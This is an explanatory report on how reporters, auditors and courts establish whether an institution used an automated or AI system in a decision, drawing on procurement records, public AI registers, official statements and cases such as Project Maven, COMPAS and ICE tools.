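# How outsiders establish which automated system an institution used

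## What it means to say that an institution used AI

Government offices, courts, police forces, armies and companies use software that scores, sorts, drafts or recommends to help make many of their decisions. People outside the institution often want to know whether such software shaped a particular decision, such as stopping a benefit, refusing probation or firing a missile at one building and not another. The institution may refuse to answer, and sometimes nobody inside it knows. Reporters, researchers, auditors and courts try to find out from contracts, leaks, lawsuits, traces in published text and their own tests.

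In this report, an automated system is any software that produces a score, label, text or recommendation for use in a decision, whether or not it learned from data. "They used AI" can mean several things about such a system, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Five questions about one stopped payment

Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's payment in March. A reporter learns that the office has a contract for a tool that gives claims a risk score from 1 to 100, and an editor wants the headline "AI cut off her benefits". The reporter has to answer five questions before the contract can support that headline.

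| Question | What it asks | What would answer it at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Did the institution buy, build or get access to the system? | The signed contract, an invoice, a licence |
| Deployment | Was the system running in the unit that made the decision, at the time? | Staff accounts or server logs from the claimant's own branch in March |
| Case use | Did the system process this person, target, grant or claim? | A log entry with her claim number and a score, from before the stop |
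| Influence | Would the decision have been different, or less likely, without the output? | A comparison with what the office does to files like hers when nobody has a score |
| Identity | Which product, model and version was it? | A version number in the log that fits the supplier's release records |

A record of purchase doesn't establish that an office used the software. Offices sometimes buy software and never switch it on, try it in one branch for six months, or let the licence lapse. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, point out that procurement disclosures are better suited to measuring formal adoption than day-to-day use. An office with no contract of its own may also have an AI tool, because a neighbouring agency shares it or it comes inside another supplier's product.

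An institution that runs a tool may not apply it to every file. The one at the benefits office might score only new claims, and hers might be a renewal. Even if the log has an entry for her claim, staff may not have looked at the score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could view a risk score from 1 to 20, and managers encouraged them to do so. The teams recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could view one, and they probably looked in more, since a team could look and forget to make a note. The researchers also had scores for the control families, but the teams could not see them.

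Which system an institution used and whether it influenced a decision are separate questions, and neither has to be answered first. A court may find that a score influenced a decision without knowing which version of the software produced it. Suppliers change their models, so an audit that found bias in last year's version is of little use to a claimant if the office had switched to a new one before making the decision.

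The answers can differ in real cases as well. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two people with knowledge of the situation, who said the military had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the active operation and not only in preparing it. Deployment was hardly in doubt, because Claude was then the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified platforms. The two people's account is evidence of case use but not of influence, since Axios could not confirm what Claude did. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima said such tools could be used for anything from summarizing documents to controlling autonomous drones. It was also unclear whether the military had accessed Claude through Palantir, a software contractor that builds the model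 into its products.

Seven months later, Martinez (2026) wrote that the technology's specific function remained undisclosed, even though the article is titled *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*. Martinez was reporting on an appeals court ruling that mentions a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation", which the judges did not name. Martinez also wrote that Anthropic makes special versions of Claude for national security clients, so the name "Claude" only partly identifies the system.

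### AI, fixed rules and the person who decides

"AI" is another weak word in the editor's headline. The term "AI system" is best kept for automated systems built on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. Large language models are the best-known kind. A rule that an official wrote, such as "stop the payment if savings exceed the limit", is not AI. Neither is a spreadsheet or a database match, such as a nightly comparison of claimants' names with payroll records. If a database match stopped the payment, the headline is false, even though the office owns an AI tool and even if the tool was running that night.

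The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, draws the line in nearly the same place. It excludes fixed human-written rules, database filters and standard spreadsheets. The Act's category is wider than machine learning in one respect, because it includes expert systems, which reason from knowledge that human specialists have encoded. The Commission also excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. (Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of facts about a case into a probability.) The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that a logistic regression that helps decide who is eligible for public benefits does fall under the Act.

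That is very close to the invented tool, and to many real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that most of the instruments in use appear to be old statistical models, whatever people call them. One is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which some US judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It combines nine factors, with weights that seem to come from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. The Colorado child-protection tool is also a logistic regression, but its developers trained it on about 500,000 past referrals with several hundred features, and Grimon and Mills call it machine learning. A reporter would do better to describe what the tool does (for example, it compares this claim with past overpayments and returns a number) than to argue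 over what to call it, since the five questions are the same either way.

Systems also differ in who acts on their output. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who formally makes the decision. In an automatic decision, the output takes effect without human intervention. A recommendation that the software applies by itself is therefore a decision in the European Commission's terms. At the benefits office, a caseworker who sees a score of 87 and then stops the payment has had decision support, whereas a program that suspends every claim scoring above 80 makes automatic decisions.

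The human role in a decision made with AI can be very small. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, discusses a +972 Magazine report about Lavender, a system that reportedly proposed residents of Gaza as targets for the Israeli military. According to the report, the operator checked only whether the proposed person was male. The facts are disputed, and Wolf does not assume the report is accurate. But such an arrangement would still be decision support, because a human would make the final decision.

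### Influence

A signature establishes who is responsible for a decision. Whether a score influenced that decision is a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the decision-maker had never seen the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare *D*<sub>H</sub>, the decision of a human alone, with *D*<sub>H+M</sub>, the decision of a human with the machine's advice. Only one of these decisions is ever made for any one claimant.

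A Wisconsin case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an automated score influenced a decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment aloud when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been the same without the score. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because other, independent factors supported it. One justice, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that a court may consider the score but may not rely on it for the sentence. Nobody doubted that the judge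 had read the score, but the evidence about its influence was largely the judge's own account, given in defence of the decision.

People may misjudge how much an AI influenced their decisions. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had both AI summaries and information from other users. The AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so, even though the participants were not especially trusting of AI. Judges, unlike these participants, have to give reasons in public, which may make their accounts more accurate. But the result is still a reason to treat "I would have done the same anyway" as weak evidence. An official who wants to blame the computer might instead overstate its influence.

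The rate at which officials agree with a tool can overstate how often it changes their decisions. Suppose a caseworker stops 70 out of 100 payments that the tool has flagged. If the caseworker would have stopped 60 of those 70 from the file alone, the tool changed only ten decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) formalizes this for judges. In its model, each judge has a default decision for every case, and advice can change the outcome only where it differs from that default, so a judge agrees with the advice at least as often as they respond to it.

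The first randomized trial of the PSA fits the pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who were given the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Yet *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used the trial's preliminary data, found that providing the score had little overall effect on the decisions. This evidence is narrow, because the study evaluated only one judge, according to Grimon and Mills. Later, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Accuracy is a separate question from influence, because advice can change many decisions without changing the share that are correct.

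A tool can also influence which decisions an institution makes without changing their total, so counting decisions can miss its effect. In the Colorado trial, which covered 4,681 children, access to the score left the overall rate of investigations unchanged. But teams that could see a score chose different families to investigate, and injury-related hospital admissions were 21 percent lower among the children in their cases.

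Random assignment measures influence across a group, but it can't identify the families whose decisions the score changed. Evidence about a single claimant has to come from how that person's claim was handled. If the caseworker wrote "stop payment" on Monday and the score arrived on Tuesday, the score did not cause that decision. If office instructions send every claim scoring above 80 to review, and nothing else in the file would have sent this claim there, the score's influence is hard to deny, even if the reviewer read the file carefully.

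### How much a clue is worth

Outsiders seldom get the log entry. They get a letter, a date or a remark, and have to judge how far it should move them. Two quantities help. The base rate is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence about the particular case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, connects them:

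posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the reporter has good reason to think that the tool scored one in five of the claims whose payments the office stopped. The prior odds that it scored this claimant's claim are 1 to 4. The claimant's letter carries an unexplained code. The reporter works out from many other letters that the code appears in 60 percent of scored cases and 10 percent of unscored ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

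1/4 × 6 = 3/2

Odds of 3 to 2 are a probability of 60 percent, which is enough to keep investigating but not enough to publish. If the tool had scored only one stopped claim in a hundred, the same letter would leave the probability at about 6 percent. The contract does not change the odds at this stage. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because the office holds it whether or not the tool scored this particular woman. The 60 percent applies only to case use. A second clue multiplies the odds again, provided that its source does not depend on the first. The legal standard of proof determines how high the odds must be before a court or an audit office may make a finding.

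### Who can ask and who can compel

Reporters and academic researchers have almost no power to compel disclosure. They can file requests under freedom-of-information laws, which bind public bodies but have exemptions. Otherwise they depend on what people tell them and what they can observe from outside. State audit offices usually have a legal right to the papers of the bodies they audit, while private auditors see only what the client agrees to show them. Many legislatures can summon witnesses and demand documents, though governments often resist when secrets are involved. International fact-finding missions generally need a state's consent to enter its territory or read its files.

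Litigants can get a court to compel disclosure. In many countries, a lawsuit has a stage called discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In US suits against federal agencies, the government normally has to produce the administrative record, the papers on which it based its action. Even then, there may be little to read. Anthropic sued after the government labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The judge called the record the government submitted "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At the benefits office, the claimant may be better placed than the reporter, because in many systems a person who appeals against a stopped payment can demand the file, which may include the log entry if the office kept one.

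## Official statements and public registers of AI use

Outsiders usually begin by asking the institution or by looking up what it has published about its software. They get a spokesperson's statement, a remark from an interview or an entry in a public register. How much weight each deserves depends on who supplied it, what that person could know, which of the five questions it answers, and what the institution gains if people believe it.

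### Reading a statement

A technology chief knows which tools an agency runs but probably not what happened to a particular file, while the caseworker who handled that file may not know which company's model produced the score in it. Press officers know what colleagues have told them, so it is worth asking which records anyone checked before the press office replied.

The exact wording of an official statement matters, and paraphrase easily loses it. In March 2026 Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, and the British newspaper The Independent published a joint investigation that covered Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find possible targets in satellite images and video. Both repeated a remark from a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency had taken over Maven. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)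 has Whitworth crediting Maven with 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) gives the figure as 1,000 targeting recommendations. The first wording suggests that Maven makes decisions automatically, while the second suggests that it supports human decisions, so anyone relying on the number needs to consult the speech.

Institutions have reasons both to overstate and to understate their use of AI. Talk of AI impresses the legislators who set an agency's budget and the investors who buy a company's shares, and some companies have claimed to use AI when they did not. After something goes wrong, the same institution may prefer to play down the software's role, because a claimant's lawyer will ask whether anyone tested it. An institution may therefore describe the same tool very differently in a budget speech and in a reply to a lawyer's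 letter.

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a convenient one, because few officials would make it if it were false. Two remarks in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* show the difference. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Ueland was speaking for an administration that wants agencies to use more AI. NASA had just disclosed 425 uses of AI, up from 18 the year before, but its spokeswoman said that its actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to list research projects it used to leave out. Her account is easier to believe because she passed up the chance to claim credit for the increase. Even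 so, a candid speaker can be wrong, and an admission is still hearsay if the speaker never saw the records.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On January 28, 2024, a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three American service members. The US struck back on February 2 against Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that its forces had hit more than 85 targets with more than 125 precision munitions. One missile struck a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead and was standing next to the car. His brother Anmar, a nurse, said the family needed two days to gather his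 remains.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, gave the interview reported in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. Bloomberg paraphrased Moore as saying that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets of the February 2 strikes, which Bloomberg also put at more than 85. The algorithms came from Project Maven. Moore stressed that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them, and that a human checked every step involving AI.

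The military took longer to discuss the deaths. On December 31, 2024, it admitted that its strikes on the day al-Rawi was killed had killed two civilians. Airwars noted that it did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria. A letter to al-Rawi's brother, dated January 29, 2025, expressed condolences but gave no account of the strike. In July 2025, a Pentagon report confirmed that the strike had killed one man and that officials had contacted his family. These admissions were against the military's interest, since it could have pointed to a local source that listed al-Rawi among a militia brigade's dead. Airwars counted him only in its highest estimate because of that listing. The military's decision to accept the death as a mistake is good evidence that he was a civilian, but it has no bearing on whether AI was used.

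Airwars and The Independent then asked Centcom whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that after a comprehensive internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that Centcom had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

Moore's remarks are strong evidence of deployment. As Centcom's technology chief, Moore was in a position to know which software its units ran, and described how they had moved from a year of exercises to real operations after October 7, 2023. Moore had a reason to advertise the technology, but also volunteered that in exercises an AI recommendation engine often did worse than humans at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon.

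Moore's remarks are weaker evidence that Maven was used in the strike that killed al-Rawi. Centcom gave the same figure, more than 85, for the whole wave, so read literally, his claim covers that strike. But the wording is Bloomberg's, and Moore may have meant only that Maven helped compile the target list, not that it contributed to every item. An unnamed American official also told the news site Arabi21 that the US had hit a small number of "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began. Analysts would have had less time to run those through the usual process, though Maven could have spotted them too. The phrase "narrow down" implies that Maven had some influence on the choice of targets, but nobody has said which ones analysts would have missed without it.

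The value of "no indication" depends on where the investigators looked. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, and reported that they were meant to establish whether civilians were harmed and had not so far covered the technology behind the choice of target. If this investigation was like the others, it would have found no indication of AI whether or not Maven had picked out the target, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Finding only human analysts' work in the targeting file would have been much better evidence, but Centcom did not elaborate.

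Airwars wrote that the second reply apparently contradicted the first. It does if the first meant that investigators had ruled AI out, but not if it meant only that nobody had come across any sign of AI. In that case, the denial was only weak evidence that AI had not been used. The second reply is also odd, because the figure of 85 described the whole wave and Centcom did not dispute that this strike was part of it.

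Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second reply implies that the US keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That would be embarrassing to admit, which makes the reply more credible. But "no way of knowing" is also a convenient answer, because it ends the conversation without making a claim that anyone could later disprove. Records may exist that the press office never saw. Whitworth said in 2025 that AI-generated intelligence products now carry a standard disclosure. If analysts keep that disclosure in the target file, it could settle the question for later strikes, but there is no evidence that anyone was applying it in February 2024.

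Together, the statements make it almost certain that the institution deployed the system, and more likely than not that it used the system in this case. They leave open whether the system influenced the outcome. Airwars phrased its headline as a question, and the evidence does not yet justify stating it as fact.

### Kinds of denial

If the reporter from the earlier example asks the benefits office whether AI stopped the claimant's payment, the office can deny it in several ways.

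| Kind of denial | The office's reply | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "No AI system processed this claim." | Very little, if the speaker checked the logs |
| Narrowly worded | "AI did not stop this payment." | A score sent the claim to the caseworker who stopped it |
| Private definition | "We use analytics, not AI." | A machine-learning model scored the claim |
| A human decided | "A caseworker made the decision." | The caseworker saw a score of 87 first |
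| Refusal | "We can neither confirm nor deny it." | Anything |

A flat denial is the most useful official statement to an outsider, because a single log entry would disprove it and the official who made it would be accountable for the error. The denial may still be an honest mistake. According to ExecutiveGov, officials at the US Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, believed between 2021 and 2023 that the agency had no reportable AI uses. In 2024 a senator asked why it had not reported certain uses, although it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes. An agency can also use "reportable" in a sense it has not disclosed. Outsiders can avoid this problem by asking whether any software scored, ranked or flagged the file, rather than whether AI was used.

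Militaries usually answer questions about their use of AI by saying that a human made the decision. The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper of Centcom gave this answer during the 2026 war with Iran. He confirmed that the military used advanced AI to process large amounts of data, and said that humans kept the final decision on targets. His claim about the final decision would be true of any decision-support system, even one whose recommendations officers approve without reading.

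How much a refusal to answer reveals depends on how the institution usually responds. If an agency never discusses its systems, it would refuse whether or not it had used AI, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. If the agency readily denied using AI in nine earlier cases but refuses to answer in the tenth, the refusal suggests that it used AI in that case. An agency that understands this will also refuse when it has not used AI, so that its refusals don't give away the cases where it has.

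### The US inventory

Officials fill in a public register before anyone has asked about a particular case, so they have less reason to tailor an entry to a dispute. The largest is the US federal inventory of AI use cases. A presidential order created it in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The latest full edition, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

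GovExec reported that the number of listed uses had grown 105 percent since 2024, while FedScoop reported growth of nearly 70 percent. GovExec used a 2024 total of 1,757 for comparison, whereas FedScoop had earlier reported that the 2024 inventory ultimately reached 2,133. Neither percentage measures growth in the government's use of AI, since NASA alone added about 400 entries by changing what it counted. Most of the entries are plans or pilots, and agencies had already retired about 9 percent of all listed uses. An entry is therefore evidence of deployment only if its status and dates fit the decision in question.

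OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI that they are developing, buying, testing or running, or have just retired, even if it comes inside another product or a contractor operates it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is AI inside national security systems elsewhere in government. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the AI already helps make decisions about individuals. Atkinson and O'Bryan observe that outsiders are often most interested in the areas that the rules exempt.

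OMB also names twenty everyday uses that an agency may report collectively, unless they are high-impact. These include summarizing a long report, writing a first draft and sorting incoming email. If a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarize a claimant's file, the inventory may therefore record only that the agency uses such tools in general.

Agencies may withhold entries from the public version of their inventories for reasons that freedom-of-information law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. The Justice Department held back some details of its previous inventory as sensitive to law enforcement, and wrote that it had preferred to release part of an entry rather than withhold all of it (DOJ, 2025).

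On the form, agencies give each use's supplier, start date, stage of development and a description of its outputs, but nothing about individual decisions. The closest the form comes to recording the AI's influence is the label "high-impact", which applies when an output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies apply the label themselves, and it brings extra duties such as testing and an appeal process. In the 2025 edition, they marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, often because the AI was not the principal basis for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to establish whether a tool is part of the decision process at all.

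### What auditors found in it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, has checked the inventories several times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the entries of 20 civilian agencies and found that only five had given complete information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed tools that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed two AI tools for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the department did not check whether its entries were AI. DHS wrote a stricter review process that October.

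Comparing entries with the rules turns up blank fields and wrong labels, but it is a poor way to find a system that nobody listed. Sometimes an agency has published no inventory at all. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026. Its officials could not establish why there had been none before, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

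FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that even the new inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to the agency's inspector general. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for what contracting documents called a fraud prevention pilot. Managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, but OMB's rules required the agency to list the pilot either way. A reporter who trusted the inventory over the contract would have wrongly concluded that the agency had no such pilot.

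### Immigration enforcement in the inventory

Law enforcement was the most common use of AI that DHS reported for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Entries from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, show what outsiders can establish from a register and how late the information can appear.

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the news site 404 Media revealed it on June 26, 2025, from a leaked email telling officers to use it on people they could not identify. The app entered the inventory seven months later, with a start date of May 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* called the entry the first official confirmation that the technology came from NEC, a Japanese company.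 The entry is good evidence that ICE acquired and deployed the app, and it partly identifies the system. Someone ICE officers stopped in the street that summer would still need other evidence that an officer had used the app on them.

A register entry can be accurate and still leave out most of what matters. ELITE is a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants. DHS decided that it was not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", according to the entry quoted in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). 404 Media obtained the user guide, and Tech Policy Press's summary of that reporting describes a map filled with potential deportation targets, each with a dossier and a confidence score for the address. The address may be the most important output for officers choosing which door to knock on. Whether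 it is the "principal basis" for a raid depends on how much it influences the decision, and DHS's denial on that point is narrowly worded.

The department revised its inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. In January, ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The July entry gave a start date of June 2025, so for about a year the public record had omitted the tool's use or misstated it. ICE also moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status and deleted the fields on safeguards, although DHS said the reader had been operational since September 2025. The July version dropped an assistant for airport security staff, in use since December 2024, without explanation.

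ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which since February 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use in their inventories for only one more year. Someone checking in 2029 whether ICE scored them in 2022 could find nothing in that year's inventory, so outsiders have good reason to save a dated copy of every edition.

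### The British and Dutch registers, and what a missing entry shows

The United Kingdom's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025) notes that the standard comes with a policy on scope and exemptions, last updated in December 2024. The government had published 125 records after a drive to cover the in-scope tools that its departments had identified by March 2025, but the drive left out the public bodies attached to those departments. The British total is far smaller than the American one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the US inventory includes plans, pilots and much research.

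The Dutch algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, includes simple rule-based algorithms as well as machine learning, so an entry alone does not show that a system uses AI. Publication has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies directly and counted 433 AI systems, some still experimental. About 5 percent of the 433 were in the register.

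Judging roughly from that figure, a missing entry is weak evidence that a body has no system. The chance of finding no entry is about 95 percent if the body has a system and 100 percent if it has none, a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Someone who initially put the probability that the body has a system at 50 percent would lower it to about 49 percent. If the register covered 90 percent of systems, the ratio would be 0.1, and they would lower it to about 9 percent.

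No one has published a comparable figure for the US inventory, and a single figure would not fit every kind of system. The Pentagon doesn't have to list anything, so for a military system such as Maven the ratio is 1, and a missing entry is no evidence either way. The ratio is close to 1 for chatbots that staff use to draft and summarize. For a civilian agency's tool that scores people, a missing entry is modest evidence that the agency has not deployed it, and weaker evidence if the tool is only a few months old.

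A register may also list a system under another name. ICE's chief information officer was publicly discussing STELLA, the agency's platform for building AI tools, in January 2026. FedScoop established through a records request that the inventory lists it as the "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant" (*ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, 2026). A search for "STELLA" could easily have missed that entry, so it is safer to search by supplier and function as well.

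## Procurement records and information requests

When an institution buys software, officials write most of the paperwork before anyone disputes a decision. Some of it is online, and outsiders have to ask for the rest. They can also use freedom-of-information requests to get records unrelated to the purchase, such as training slides and chat logs.

### Following a purchase

Suppose a reporter has heard that a benefits office scores claims automatically but has never seen a contract. The search usually starts with the tender, the notice in which the office invites companies to bid. In the United States this is often a request for proposal, which sets out what the buyer needs and asks vendors for detailed offers. Bidders can't price a vague request, so a tender may describe the planned system in more detail than the press office will. But it is evidence only that the office wanted such a system,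 since tenders can be cancelled. The notice also rarely identifies a product, because the office has not chosen one yet.

The award notice names the winning company, usually with a price and a date. It is good evidence that the institution bought a system, but it identifies the product only if the company sells just one that fits. The statement of work, the part of the contract that lists what the supplier must deliver, often identifies the product. It may also list the branches that will get the software, the databases it will connect to and the date it should go live. These are only plans, and software projects often run late. Even so, a reporter needs to know early if the software was planned only for the northern branches and the claimant's branch is in the south.

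Contract amendments are easy to overlook. If an office extended its contract after two years, somebody there probably still wanted the tool. An office can also add AI through an amendment. For example, it may have bought case-management software in 2021 and added a risk-scoring module in 2025 without a new tender.

Of the purchasing records, invoices come closest to showing that the office used the tool. An invoice for a flat annual fee shows only that the office paid, but some suppliers charge for each claim they score. Suppose the March invoice covers 40,000 scores and the office handled 50,000 claims that month. If each score belongs to a different claim, the tool scored four claims in five, and the prior odds that it scored this claimant's are 4 to 1. The unexplained code in her letter has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the odds to 24 to 1, or 96 percent. This calculation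 would be wrong if the tool scores only new claims and hers was a renewal. Purchasing records can support only this kind of estimate about an individual claim, because the office and its supplier have no reason to name claimants in them.

The company on the award notice may not have made the software. Public bodies often buy through resellers, which hold standing contracts for many products, and the notice may give only the reseller's name and the words "software licences". In that case, the product appears in the quote or order form. A winning bidder can also build its system on a subcontractor's model, which the statement of work might not name.

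The same system can also remain in use under a second name, so a search for the first name can miss it. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a scorecard for welfare fraud that the Netherlands phased out nationally in 2020. Lighthouse, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained documents showing that a number of municipalities had gone on using separate software, DPS-Matrix, which contained exactly the same scoring algorithm. Its reporting partners tracked down the original developers to confirm that the calculations matched.

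### What the purchasing records miss

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines how cities buy AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They checked the interviews against purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. They found interviewees through personal contacts, because city staff were more willing to speak openly to researchers they had some connection with. The sample leans towards large cities.

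All seven cities were already using AI from outside suppliers, and five could not build their own. A full tender followed about six standard steps, and in some cities the council had to approve every contract, which creates a public record. But cities often acquired AI without running a full tender. Staff could use a government purchasing card to buy anything below a certain price at their own discretion, and many AI tools cost little or nothing. One city paid $5 for a generative AI pilot. A city could also "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated, in which case the tender is in the other government's files. Suppliers also donate some tools, as Palantir did when it gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology.

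An IT director whom Johnson and colleagues call "Adrian" said that his department struggled to learn about cheap purchases until other departments had made them. In "Mari's" city, even a donation needed a contract and a scope of work. "Hana's" city reviewed AI through a central purchasing system, which she was fairly confident would catch any AI system. Finding no record is therefore decent evidence that Hana's city has no tool, but hardly any evidence that Adrian's has none.

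An office can start using AI without buying it. A supplier may add an assistant to software the office already has, and the old contract won't mention it, though release notes or revised terms of service might. A free trial can end before the purchasing department hears of it. A team may borrow log-ins from a neighbouring agency that holds the licence. Staff can also use a chatbot through their personal accounts, which leaves nothing in the office's books unless they claim the cost back. Card statements, expense claims, help-desk tickets and the IT department's list of approved software are better places to look for such uses than the contract register.

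### Chinese military tenders that name DeepSeek

Outsiders studying a foreign military may have little evidence except tenders. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, drew on a procurement platform run by China's People's Liberation Army. It found dozens of documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These were a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which posts around 25,000 a day.

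Reuters saw the Jamestown study early and did its own search, which found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to the Reuters text in the Taipei Times (2025). Its lower count still confirms that such tenders exist, but a notice that both teams read counts as only one source.

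A tender that names DeepSeek shows that a unit wanted a tool built on it, and an award shows that the unit ordered something, though not necessarily the model. The defence contracts that Cheung and Lau describe for Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners, are all for AI hardware. They are evidence that the buyers got computers, but not of which model runs on them. The name "DeepSeek" also covers several models, including R1 and V3.

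Cheung and Lau have to rely on other evidence to show deployment. A senior engineer at an aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who helped develop two Chinese fighter jets, said that his team was using DeepSeek. He was in a position to know, but the institute belongs to a state aircraft maker and is not a military unit. Most police applications were still pilots, and the police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent", so the word "use" in their title is stronger than most of the tenders support.

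*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The collection probably underrepresents the most important systems, because it contains nothing classified and the PLA aimed the requests especially at companies that had not worked with it before. A unit can also run a DeepSeek model without a tender, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download.

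The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual documents because they are sensitive. Readers who want to check a quotation have to write to them. Tenders, like register entries, are worth saving while they are online.

### Asking for records by name

Freedom-of-information laws give people a right to records, but officials generally don't have to create new ones to answer a question. Naming the types of record therefore works better than asking whether the office uses AI. A reporter might describe what the software does, without mentioning AI, and limit the period: "Please send the user guide, training slides and impact assessments for any software that gave benefit claims a score, rank or flag between January 1 and March 31."

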